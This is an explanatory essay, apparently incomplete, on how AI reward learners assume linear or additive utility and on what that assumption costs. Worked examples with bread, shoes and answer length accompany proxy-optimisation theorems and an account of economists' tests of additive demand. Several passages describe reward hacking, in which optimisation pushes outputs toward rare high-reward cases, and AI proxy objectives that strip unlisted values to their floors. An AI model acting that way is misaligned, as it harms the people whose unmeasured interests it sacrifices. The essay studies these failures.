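# Substitutes, complements and satiation in how AI systems model human preferences

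## What do substitutes, complements and satiation mean, and where do AI systems assume them away?

Many AI systems learn what people want from the choices people make. A streaming service logs what its customers play, engineers record an expert driver, and a chatbot company pays people to say which of two answers is better. A program uses records like these to assign a number to every possible outcome, and the system then searches for outcomes with high numbers. Economists call a rule that gives preferred outcomes higher numbers a utility function. Machine-learning researchers mostly call it a "reward", and a reward learner is any system that infers a reward from people's choices, ratings or behaviour.

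Most outcomes have parts. A meal has dishes, a playlist has songs, and an answer to a medical question has facts, warnings and a tone. The easiest way to score the whole is to score each part and add up the scores. This works when the value of each part doesn't depend on the others. But a second umbrella is worth little to someone who already has one, and a torch is worth little without batteries.

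### Three classes of utility function

Suppose an outcome consists of quantities x₁, x₂, …, xₙ of n goods, where a "good" can be anything a person cares about, from litres of milk to the accuracy of an answer. The marginal utility of a good is the utility a person gains from one more unit of it, given what they already have. Three classes of utility function differ in what marginal utility can depend on.

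A linear utility is a weighted sum of quantities:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

One more unit of good i always adds wᵢ, whether the person has none of it or a warehouse full. An additive utility replaces each weight with a function that may curve:

u(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

With an additive utility function, the tenth litre of milk can be worth less than the first, but the amount of cereal you have makes no difference to the value of milk. With a general utility function, u(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the marginal utility of one good can depend on the amounts of all the others. Linear functions are a special case of additive functions, which are a special case of general ones.

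A fully general model needs a separate utility for every bundle of goods. If each good is either present or absent, n goods make 2ⁿ possible bundles, so ten goods need 1,024 utilities, whereas a linear function needs only ten weights. *SHOPPER* (Ruiz, Athey and Blei, 2017) modelled supermarket baskets drawn from nearly six thousand products, and no dataset will ever contain most of the possible baskets. A linear function's weights are also easy to interpret. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) acknowledges both advantages, but cites a survey of 83 biomedical papers that relied on a linear model, only 15 of which had directly checked whether a straight line fitted.

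### Substitutes and complements

Two goods are substitutes if having one lowers the value of the other, and complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their values apart. To test a pair, A and B, compare two totals:

u(both) + u(neither) against u(A alone) + u(B alone)

If the left side is larger, A and B are complements. If the right side is larger, they are substitutes. Some invented numbers for a shopper planning tacos, with the utility of an empty basket set at 0:

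| Pair | u(A alone) | u(B alone) | u(both) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taco shells and taco seasoning | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 > 4: complements |
| Two brands of taco shells | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 < 6: substitutes |
| Taco shells and dish soap | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 = 5: independent |

Rearranged, the comparison tests whether the marginal utility of A is higher in a basket that holds B, u(both) − u(B alone), than in an empty basket, u(A alone) − u(neither). For the shopper above, seasoning adds 1 to an empty basket and 4 to a basket with shells in it. An additive function makes the two values equal for every pair of goods, whatever the shape of its components, so a learner restricted to additive functions cannot represent complements or substitutes even when the data contain many of them.

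The extreme cases have simple formulas. If someone needs only one car, a set of cars is worth as much to them as the best car in it, so utility is the maximum of the cars' values. Someone with left and right shoes can make only as many pairs as they have shoes of the scarcer kind, so utility is the minimum of the two counts.

Economists often define the same ideas through prices. Two products are complements if demand for one rises when the other gets cheaper, and substitutes if demand for one rises when the other gets more expensive. Ruiz and colleagues use this version, partly because products bought together aren't necessarily complements. Their example is baby formula and diapers. The same parents buy both, but they want diapers just as much when a shop runs out of formula.

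The bundle test compares differences in utility, so its result depends on the scale of the numbers as well as their order. If a person's utility is x × y, with both quantities positive, one more unit of x adds y. That gain grows with y, so the test classes the goods as complements. The logarithm of that utility, log x + log y, ranks every outcome the same way, but because it is a sum, the test classes the same goods as independent. Kitch and Shah work with a wide additive class that includes such cases, because it allows any utility of the form F(v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ)), where F is increasing. They also define a broader class that contains products of criteria, for interactions that no increasing function of a sum can produce.

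Kitch and Shah studied 75,859 reviews from the 2026 round of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. Kitch and Shah fitted a function that predicts the overall rating from the three scores, requiring only that the prediction never fall as a score rises. One extra point on a criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other criteria were scored 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were scored 3 or 4. A strictly linear fit had the worst error on held-out reviews of all the versions they tried, so reviewers do not take a weighted sum. Whether soundness and contribution are complements in any deeper sense is less certain, because a plain sum passed through an upward-bending F would produce the same pattern, and Kitch and Shah leave measuring complementarity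 as an open problem.

### Diminishing returns and two kinds of satiation

Everyday talk of having had "enough" covers three different things.

Diminishing returns means that marginal utility stays positive but falls as the quantity grows. A second bedroom makes a bigger difference to a family than a sixth, though most families would still want the sixth. This is closely related to substitution, because each identical unit partly substitutes for the next, so u(2) + u(0) is less than u(1) + u(1).

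A satiation point is the quantity beyond which more of a good adds nothing or does harm. For example, salt improves soup up to some amount, and past that amount every pinch makes it worse.

Temporary satiation is a drop in enjoyment that follows repeated consumption and later wears off. Someone who has eaten curry three nights in a row would rather have something else on the fourth, but is happy to eat curry again by the following week. Their taste for curry is the same throughout, and only the time since they last ate it has changed.

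An additive function can represent diminishing returns and a satiation point, because each vᵢ can flatten or turn downward, but a linear function can represent neither. Even an additive function can't represent temporary satiation if the learner values each evening separately and adds up the results, because curry on Tuesday makes curry on Wednesday less valuable, which makes the two substitutes.

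Curves like these are easy to find in data. Kitch and Shah also fitted 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2019 and looked at how the overall rating changes with one criterion while the others stay at three stars. Raising service from one star to two made a large difference, but raising service, location or value from four to five made essentially none. In an interview study they cite on who should have priority for a donated kidney, 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

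### How a reward learner works

Take the chatbot company. It shows a worker a prompt with two answers, and the worker picks the better one. Once it has a large collection of such picks, the company needs an assumption that connects them to a reward. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

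P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves these chances the same.

Economists derive this formula from utility. Suppose that a shopper assigns each item a fixed utility plus a random disturbance, and takes the item with the highest total. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the chance of choosing an item is e raised to its utility, divided by the sum of that expression over all available items. Ruiz and colleagues build their supermarket model on this rule. With only two items, the rule is the Bradley-Terry formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*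 (2026) also links reward to a hidden utility, and warns that when the comparisons come from many people who disagree, the fitted score reflects both their preferences and a rule for combining them.

The next step is to fit the rewards. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard method for language models. Engineers attach a small extra layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number. The result is a reward model. For each comparison, training reduces −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), which raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score. The adjustment is largest when the model scored the rejected answer higher. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This last stage gives the procedure its name, reinforcement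 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Other systems learn preferences from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone do a task, such as driving, and infers a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense.

The Bradley-Terry formula needs one number per option but doesn't restrict where that number comes from, so it allows for substitutes, complements and satiation of every kind. The assumption that values add up comes from other parts of AI systems.

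### Four places where a sum enters

The oldest of these is a sum over the features of an outcome. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used linear approximations of the reward when there were too many possible situations to list. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to highway driving. They described each situation by features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and set the reward to w·φ(s), the sum of each feature of situation s multiplied by its weight. Researchers still use linear rewards, mostly for convenience. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adopts one because it makes the learning algorithm tractable. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, choose one because their method halves the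 range of possible weights with each question to a human, and the geometry behind this halving only makes sense for linear rewards.

Shi and Knox repeat a defence, which they credit to Ng and Russell, that the features themselves can be non-linear. A designer can use the logarithm of speed as a feature, or speed multiplied by rainfall, and a weighted sum of such features will then include curves and interactions. But the designer has to think of the interaction beforehand. A learner that has speed and rainfall only as separate features will fit a weight to each without detecting the missing interaction.

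A more recent approach is to sum over the criteria in a rubric, a list of requirements against which an AI judge scores a response. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. In one version of their method, a judge model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the weight of all the criteria. An "essential" criterion weighs 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important and one optional. An answer that meets only the two essential criteria earns 2.0 out of 3.0, and so does an answer that misses one essential criterion and meets the other three. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as criteria compensating for one another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026)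 objects that a flat sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist, which can't represent one criterion depending on another.

The rule that combines several scores into one reward is called aggregation, and it need not be a sum. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall score. But summing or averaging is still the default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper also shows that the stated weights can be misleading. When a judge gives graded scores, a criterion's real influence is its weight times the gap between the judge's average score for responses that satisfy it and for responses that don't. That gap varies widely between criteria. The paper's remedy limits how far any single criterion can move the reward, but it still adds the limited scores together.

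AI systems also add up rewards over time, for example when a person compares two short stretches of a robot's behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that nearly all the recent work they surveyed put the total reward of each stretch into the logistic formula. In their example of how this can go wrong, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the stretch ends, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total, although most people would prefer the second car's outcome. Their alternative scores each step by how far it falls short of the best available move, which handles this case but still adds up the scores across steps.

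A model that adds up rewards over time can still represent temporary satiation if the description of each step includes what the person has recently consumed. Without that information, the third curry in a row gets the same reward as the first. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward for a given situation and action, while human preferences change with experience.

Finally, a recommender that scores each song separately and shows the ten highest finds the best possible list only if the value of a list is the sum of its songs' scores. That sum is no lower when all ten are versions of one song. The supermarket model of Ruiz and colleagues includes the interactions between items that such a sum omits. It calculates the utility of a basket by adding a term for each item and a term for each pair of items, which is positive if the two are complements and negative if they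 are substitutes. Without the pair terms, the utility would be a sum of separate item scores, as in the song recommender.

A large neural network can respond to a text in highly non-linear ways, so a reward model that reads a complete answer can learn that a second example helps less than the first, or that a warning is useless without the instruction it refers to. But it cannot affect how its scores are combined afterwards. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) reports that robotics researchers have used both linear functions and deep networks to score single steps, and in both cases the scores are added up. Rubrics work the same way. Suppose one criterion is that a medical answer names the right drug, and another, of equal weight, is that it gives the right dose. Even if a judge model marks both correctly every time, an answer that gives the dose but omits the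 drug gets half the reward, though it is of no use to the patient.

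## What does a linear learner get wrong, and how much can it cost?

Almost any smooth curve looks like a straight line over a short enough stretch, so a weighted sum often fits preference data well, and an engineer can use one without noticing anything wrong. The linear model becomes a problem when a system uses it to search for the outcome with the highest predicted utility, because the search often ends far from any data. The three examples below use invented numbers that are simple enough to check by hand.

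### A box of bread and cheese

A company delivers a weekly box of bread and cheese. Each unit of either costs $1, and the budget is $10. One customer's true utility for x units of bread and y units of cheese is

u(x, y) = √(xy)

Bread is worth more to this customer when there is cheese to go with it, and a box with only one of the two is worth nothing. The best box holds five units of each and gives a utility of 5.

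The company doesn't know this. It has always sent about 2 units of bread and 8 of cheese, and it has the customer's ratings of boxes that differ slightly from that one. At (2, 8) the customer's utility is √16, or 4. An extra tenth of a unit of bread raises it by about 0.1, and an extra tenth of cheese by about 0.025, so the marginal utilities are 1 and 0.25. A linear learner infers that bread matters four times as much as cheese, and predicts a utility of x + 0.25y. This prediction is exactly right at (2, 8) and nearly right close by.

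Both goods cost the same, so the company's program spends the whole budget on the one with the larger weight:

| Box (bread, cheese) | Predicted utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| (3, 7) | 4.75 | 4.58 |
| (5, 5) | 6.25 | 5.00 |
| (8, 2) | 8.50 | 4.00 |
| (9, 1) | 9.25 | 3.00 |
| (10, 0) | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The program predicts that utility will rise from 4 to 10, but it falls to 0. The program starts in the right direction, since the customer did want more bread, and every box between (2, 8) and (8, 2) is better than the original. But the weight on bread is the same in a box with nine units as in a box with two, so the learned utility keeps rising and the program keeps adding bread.

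If the company had always sent boxes near (8, 2), the same customer's ratings would have given weights of 0.25 for bread and 1 for cheese, and the program would have sent ten units of cheese. The fitted weights are marginal utilities near the boxes the customer rated, so two companies could collect honest ratings from the same household and reach opposite conclusions about its tastes.

Collecting data around the best box doesn't fix this. At (5, 5) both marginal utilities are 0.5, so the predicted utility is (x + y)/2. This is 5 for every $10 box, so ten units of bread alone get the same predicted utility as the best box.

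### One shoe

Suppose having no shoes has a utility of 0, a single shoe has a utility of −1 because it takes up space and is useless, and a pair has a utility of 10. A learner is given these utilities without noise for all four combinations of a left and a right shoe, and fits an additive function to them by least squares.

Adding a left shoe lowers utility by 1 if there is no right shoe, and raises it by 11 if there is one. The additive fit has room for only one number, so it uses the average, 5, and does the same for the right shoe. With the constant that fits best, −3, the predictions are:

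| Bundle | Predicted utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| No shoes | −3 | 0 |
| One shoe | 2 | −1 |
| A pair | 7 | 10 |

The linear fit ranks the pair of shoes highest, so a system that can afford both will buy both, and the error does no harm. But the fit also ranks one shoe above none, so a system that can afford only one will buy it and leave its owner worse off. The loss is small for a shoe, but the same error could lead a system to pay for half a bridge, where the loss would be much larger.

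The problem would be even harder to see in real sales records, because people buy shoes in pairs. If the data contain only people with no shoes and people with a pair, an additive function with a constant of 0 and a value of 5 per shoe fits every record perfectly. It predicts a utility of 5 for a single shoe, and more records of the same kind would not change that prediction.

### The longer the better

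Let l be the length of a chatbot's answer in hundreds of words, and suppose the reader's utility is

u(l) = l − l²/8

Utility rises at first, as the answer covers more of the question. It peaks at 2 when the answer reaches 400 words, falls back to 0 at 800 words, and is negative after that.

The company has ratings for answers of 100 and 300 words, with utilities of 0.875 and 1.875. A straight line through those two points is 0.375 + 0.5l, where l is length in hundreds of words. The line keeps rising with length, so a chatbot trained to maximise it will write as much as it can. At 1,000 words the line predicts a utility of 5.375, while the true utility is −2.5. If the ratings had come from answers of 500 and 700 words instead, the line would slope downward, and the best predicted answer would have zero words.

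A reward model that scores the whole answer doesn't have to reward length linearly, and researchers have measured how length affects the scores that trained models give. But a designer who adds a fixed bonus per word has made the reward for length linear.

### Which assumption failed?

The answer-length example breaks only linearity. It has a single good, so there are no interactions between goods, and an additive learner can model it because it can fit a curve to each good. Ratings at three different lengths would be enough to determine the parabola.

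The preferences in the shoe example are not additive, and no order-preserving change of scale can make them so. Suppose some sum of separate values ranked the bundles correctly. The left shoe's contribution would have to be negative, because no shoes is better than a left shoe alone, but also positive, because a pair is better than a right shoe alone.

Bread and cheese are a less clear case. They are complements by the bundle test, but the logarithm of √(xy) is additive, as with x × y earlier, and ranks every box containing some of each in the same order. For choosing a box, the linear learner's only mistake is therefore to assume linearity. A learner that fits a curve to each good could find the best box, although it would misjudge how strongly the customer prefers one box to another.

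The distinction affects how many parameters a repair adds. Fitting a curve for each good adds a few per good, while allowing for interactions adds at least one for each pair of goods. Economists have used demand data to test whether household spending is closer to the bread example or the shoes example.

### Why linear utility predicts extreme choices

The all-bread box follows from the linear form of the utility. A dollar spent on good i buys 1/pᵢ units and adds wᵢ/pᵢ to utility, where pᵢ is the good's price and wᵢ its weight, no matter how much has already been spent on it. If bread has the highest ratio of weight to price, moving a dollar from cheese to bread raises utility every time, until no cheese is left. The best affordable bundle therefore contains a single good, unless two goods tie for the highest ratio. Then every split of the budget between them gives the same utility, and a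 one-cent change in either price moves the whole budget to one of them.

A shopper with the utility √(xy), by contrast, spends half their budget on each good whatever the prices are. If bread doubles in price, they buy half as much bread and the same amount of cheese.

Suppose a linear learner is fitted to the choices of such a customer, who always picks (5, 5) over both (10, 0) and (0, 10). Under any linear utility, the middle box scores exactly the average of the two extreme boxes, so it can't beat both. If the learner uses the Bradley-Terry model, weights that make one of these choices more likely make the other less likely. The best fit gives bread and cheese equal weights, which puts the chance of each choice at 50 per cent, even though the customer makes the same choice every time.

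A large noise term in a linear preference model can arise because people choose carelessly or because they choose carefully but want variety, and the fitted model looks the same in both cases. An engineer who treats the noise as random error will conclude that customers hardly care which option they get, even when they want variety.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a version of the same problem. Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so twice as many visits to a situation give twice the reward. Some objectives are instead concave in how often the agent visits each situation, so further visits bring diminishing returns and the best behaviour may spread visits across situations. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) shows that when the demonstrator has such an objective, the standard method can rule out the true reward. This can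 happen even if the learner knows the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, because the error comes from the assumed form of the objective.

### Errors grow when a system optimises

In the chatbot example, the straight line is off by at most 0.125 for answers between 100 and 300 words long. At 1,000 words it is off by 7.875, which is 63 times as much. A test using only held-out answers of 100 to 300 words would have shown an excellent fit.

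When utility has diminishing returns throughout, as in the bread and answer-length examples, a linear learner's errors far from the data are all overestimates. This is because a line that touches the utility curve at one point lies above it everywhere else, and a line through two points on the curve lies above it beyond them on either side. Searching for the highest prediction therefore leads to places where the prediction is most inflated.

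Similar accounts exist for rewards of every kind. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high reward goes with real quality early in a language model's training, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to learn the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A system gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 per cent and true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant score on which the rare answer does very well, and comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. This reward looks informative in ordinary use because it ranks the two common answers correctly. Average acceptability is 0.743 at the original probabilities, but it drops to 0.4 if the system always gives the answer with the highest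 reward, which is the rare one.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied how a reward model's error on its data relates to regret, which is how far the optimised behaviour falls short of the best possible. They proved that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, however small, some data distributions still allow large regret. The main cause is that optimisation changes which outcomes occur. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but they found that similar problems persist even with such penalties.

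Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, proved a starker result for continuous utilities. A learned utility can differ noticeably from the true one on an arbitrarily small fraction of outcomes and still peak at the worst outcome. The proof adds a thin spike at that outcome, and Cross and colleagues say this isn't a natural function for training to produce. The linear learner's error is more ordinary, since it comes from extending a straight line past the point where the true curve bends.

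Stopping early helps in all of these cases. Any box strictly between (2, 8) and (8, 2) beats the original, and so does any answer of between 300 and 500 words if the chatbot began at 300. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' law. In its model, a very capable agent that fully optimises a fixed, imperfect objective does worse than an agent that knows nothing, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. With limited optimisation, though, even a little information can yield an objective that improves on the starting point. The finding about full optimisation depends on a strong assumption, that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, or at best only of others in the same cluster. A linear learner instead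 generalises too far, applying what it learned about two units of bread to the tenth. The finding about limited optimisation doesn't specify when to stop, and the bread company would need to know the customer's true utility to work that out.

### Objectives that leave something out

The learners discussed so far had data on every good but got the shape of the utility function wrong. A different mistake is to leave part of what people care about out of the objective. Stuart Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system that optimises only some variables will often push the others to extreme values, which is bad if people care about them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a well-known theoretical model of this mistake and turned Russell's informal argument into theorems.

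In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s₁ to s_L. A person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute sᵢ has a minimum value, bᵢ. The person can change the world only through a robot. They can't list everything they care about, so they give the robot a proxy, a utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The robot then raises the proxy's value step by step until it reaches its maximum, or the value grows without limit.

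By Theorem 1, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Suppose a missing attribute were still above that value. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy's value, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy's value, so the state wasn't final.

If the missing attribute matters little, stripping it to its floor might be a good trade. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it must eventually be a bad one. The condition is that, for every level of utility, however low, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that either violates the constraint or is worse than the chosen level. If the condition holds, optimising any proxy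 with a missing attribute will eventually drive utility down to the chosen level or lower, provided that the attribute's floor is low enough. If the condition fails, the robot can maximise some proxy, by some route, while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

What kinds of preferences satisfy the condition? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer with a ratio that they call sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

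An attribute's sensitivity is its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, or the utility gained per unit of resources spent. For the bread company, it is marginal utility per dollar. By Proposition 1, the condition holds if U and C are both additive, the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some positive minimum, and each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows.

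So diminishing returns are enough to cause the harm in Theorem 2, even without complements or substitutes. They can come from either the numerator or the denominator of the ratio. As the robot puts more resources into the attributes in its proxy, each further unit adds less utility there, while the same unit would add at least as much as before if left in the attributes it is taking resources from.

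### The four-attribute recommender

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the squares of the four attributes can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

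Suppose each attribute has a floor of zero. The best state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, the total is 16. If the robot then raises revenue and engagement together, the total climbs to 20 when all four attributes reach 5. The robot keeps going until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which brings the total down to about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility also rises, levels off and then falls below where it started, for every possible pair of attributes in the proxy.

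True utility in this example is linear, so a learner that assumed a weighted sum of all four attributes would be correct, and a system that optimised that sum would find the best state. The damage comes entirely from leaving out two of the attributes. Only the constraint is curved, because each further unit of an attribute uses up more of the limit than the last.

### How much does Theorem 2 prove?

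In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) raises two sound objections to Theorem 2. The first is that the theorem applies only if the floor is low enough, which it may not be. In one of Neth's examples, utility is x + y, the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, both floors are zero, and the proxy is x alone. The robot ends at about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. A person who started at (3, 3) loses 1.75, but one who started at (2, 2) gains slightly, because the floor stopped the robot from reducing y any further.

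The second objection is that the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Many reasonable utility functions have one, and optimising a proxy can still be disastrous under them. For example, the bread customer's utility can't fall below zero, but a program that maximises only bread will reduce it to zero.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimising the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The box of 2 bread and 8 cheese meets the condition if cheese is the missing attribute, since any box without cheese has a utility of 0. Checking the condition requires only a ranking of states, so the scale of the utility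 function doesn't matter. But like the theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the condition covers only where the process ends, not how soon things get worse.

### A plentiful good looks like a missing one

Fitting a linear utility function to preferences that aren't linear can have much the same effect as leaving out an attribute. A linear learner estimates each good's weight from its marginal utility in the range the data cover, which is close to zero when the good has diminishing returns and people already have plenty of it. For example, someone with a working tap will give up almost nothing for another litre of water. A linear learner trained on that person's choices will give water a weight near zero, and a system that optimises the result will largely ignore water.

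In the bread company example, the weight on cheese falls quickly just because the customer has so much of it. With data near (2, 8), cheese gets a quarter of the weight of bread. With data near (0.1, 9.9), the weights are about 4.97 for bread and 0.05 for cheese, so cheese gets about a hundredth of the weight of bread. The goods most at risk are the ones people currently have in abundance, which can include the ones they would miss most.

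If the fitted weight is exactly zero, the learned reward is a proxy as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define it, and their Theorem 1 applies directly. If the weight is small but positive, the outcome depends on the constraint. With fixed prices, the good still disappears, because maximising a linear utility means spending the whole budget on the good with the highest ratio of weight to price. A curved constraint can do less harm. Suppose that the bread and cheese were subject to x² + y² ≤ 100 instead of a budget, and that the customer started at about (2.4, 9.7). The weights would still be 4 to 1, but the program would move to about (9.7, 2.4), the mirror image of the starting box, which would leave the customer's utility unchanged.

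Cross and colleagues prove a theorem about this in-between case, in which the proxy rises with every attribute people care about but trades the attributes off at the wrong rates. For example, true utility might be 2a + b and the proxy a + 2b. They assume that the set of feasible states is bounded, and look at its Pareto frontier, the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For any level of utility below the best achievable, some proxy of this kind drives true utility down to that level if and only if some state on the frontier is that bad.

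In one example, a restaurant's AI system manages a budget, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, which are all the owners care about. A proxy objective that increases with both can still be maximized by serving as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction. The only guarantee is that the system ends up on the frontier of what the budget allows, so it never wastes resources.

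Cross and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. The bread example suggests that they needn't be rare. Its frontier is the set of boxes that cost exactly $10, and the worst of these are the all-bread and all-cheese boxes. Fitting a straight line to honest ratings of ordinary boxes was enough to reach them, without anyone constructing a perverse proxy.

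### Remedies and what they assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two solutions. For both, they assume the compactness condition from Theorem 2, a concave utility function (one that never bends upward) and a convex cost function (one that never bends downward).

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy leaves out. If every omitted attribute keeps its starting value, and the proxy equals true utility with those values filled in, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This is difficult in practice because the robot would have to hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

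The other is to keep a person involved, who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either leaves the proxy alone, replaces it or switches the robot off. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check. The safest policy would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from a missing attribute only when it uses them to improve the proxy. They prove (Theorem 3) that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the moment, any improvement in the proxy is also a true improvement, as long as the robot stays close to where it started. The person can then choose a new proxy and repeat. This works if the robot moves only a little between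 checks, and only until the most sensitive missing attribute becomes as sensitive as those in the proxy.

Combining the two methods makes the process converge to the best feasible state. In each round, the person puts only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute in the proxy, and the robot holds all the others fixed.

Neth objects that this is too demanding. To find the most sensitive attribute, someone has to measure every attribute and how true utility responds to each, and a person who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests optimising the best available proxy and stopping when things seem to be getting worse. People would then need to judge only the direction of change, but harm may show up late or have several possible causes, and the system must let people switch it off.

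The objection is strong for community well-being, which nobody knows how to measure well, but weaker against a learner that has the right attributes and only gets the shape of the utility function wrong. The bread company knows how much bread and cheese is in each box, and it can ask for new ratings after every small change. At (2, 8) the marginal utilities are 1 and 0.25, so it sends a little more bread. At (3, 7) they are about 0.76 and 0.33, and at (4, 6) about 0.61 and 0.41. At (5, 5) they are equal, so the company stops there. It has reached the best box even though it used a linear model at every step.

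A program that adds one item at a time and checks the ratings after each will not find that a pair of shoes is useful. A person with no shoes is worse off with one, so the program will take the first shoe back and never try the second. The assumption that utility is concave excludes cases like this, in which utility has to fall before it rises. To find the pair, a learner needs data on the pair and a utility function that can represent its value.

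## Did additive utility survive testing on real consumer demand?

For decades economists assumed additive utility when they studied household spending, but it mostly failed when they tested it on national data. The assumption missed some interactions between pairs of goods. It also distorted estimates of how demand for each good responds to its own price and to income, which were the estimates economists most wanted.

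### Why economists assumed it

Economists estimate demand to predict how much people will buy when prices or incomes change, and they express the results as elasticities. A good's income elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when their income rises by 1 per cent. Its own-price elasticity is the percentage change when its price rises by 1 per cent. If a family buys 4 per cent more bread when its income rises by 10 per cent, its income elasticity for bread is 0.4. Economists call a good a luxury if its income elasticity is above 1, a necessity if it is between 0 and 1, and inferior if it is negative, meaning that people buy less of it as they get richer.

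The price of one good can also affect demand for another, so twelve goods have 144 price elasticities. A country's statistical office might publish one figure per good per year for twenty years, and in most of those years prices rise together. These data can't determine 144 elasticities. Angus Deaton's *A Reconsideration of the Empirical Implications of Additive Preferences* (1974) explains that economists therefore need some assumption to estimate them all. The usual choice was additivity.

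The best-known additive model is the linear expenditure system, which Richard Stone applied to British data in 1954. In this model a household first buys a minimum quantity mᵢ of each good, then divides the remaining money in fixed proportions:

spending on good i = pᵢmᵢ + bᵢ(Y − p₁m₁ − … − pₙmₙ)

Here Y is the household's income, pᵢ is the price of good i, and bᵢ is the good's share of the money left after buying the minimum quantities. Suppose a household has $100 a week. Its minimum quantities cost $60, including $20 for food, and it spends a quarter of the remaining $40 on food, so it spends $30 on food in total. If its income rises by 10 per cent, it spends $32.50 on food, so its income elasticity for food is about 0.83.

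The model's utility function is a sum of terms of the form bᵢ log(xᵢ − mᵢ), so every good has diminishing returns. The function isn't linear, despite the model's name. The customer with the utility √(xy) for bread and cheese fits the model exactly, with minimum quantities of zero and half the budget for each good. The model also has few free parameters. In *The Almost Ideal Demand System*, Blanciforti and Green (1983) put the model's count at 2n − 1 for n goods, which is 23 for twelve goods.

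### How additivity ties prices to income

A household that maximises an additive utility buys each good up to the point where

vᵢ′(xᵢ) = λpᵢ

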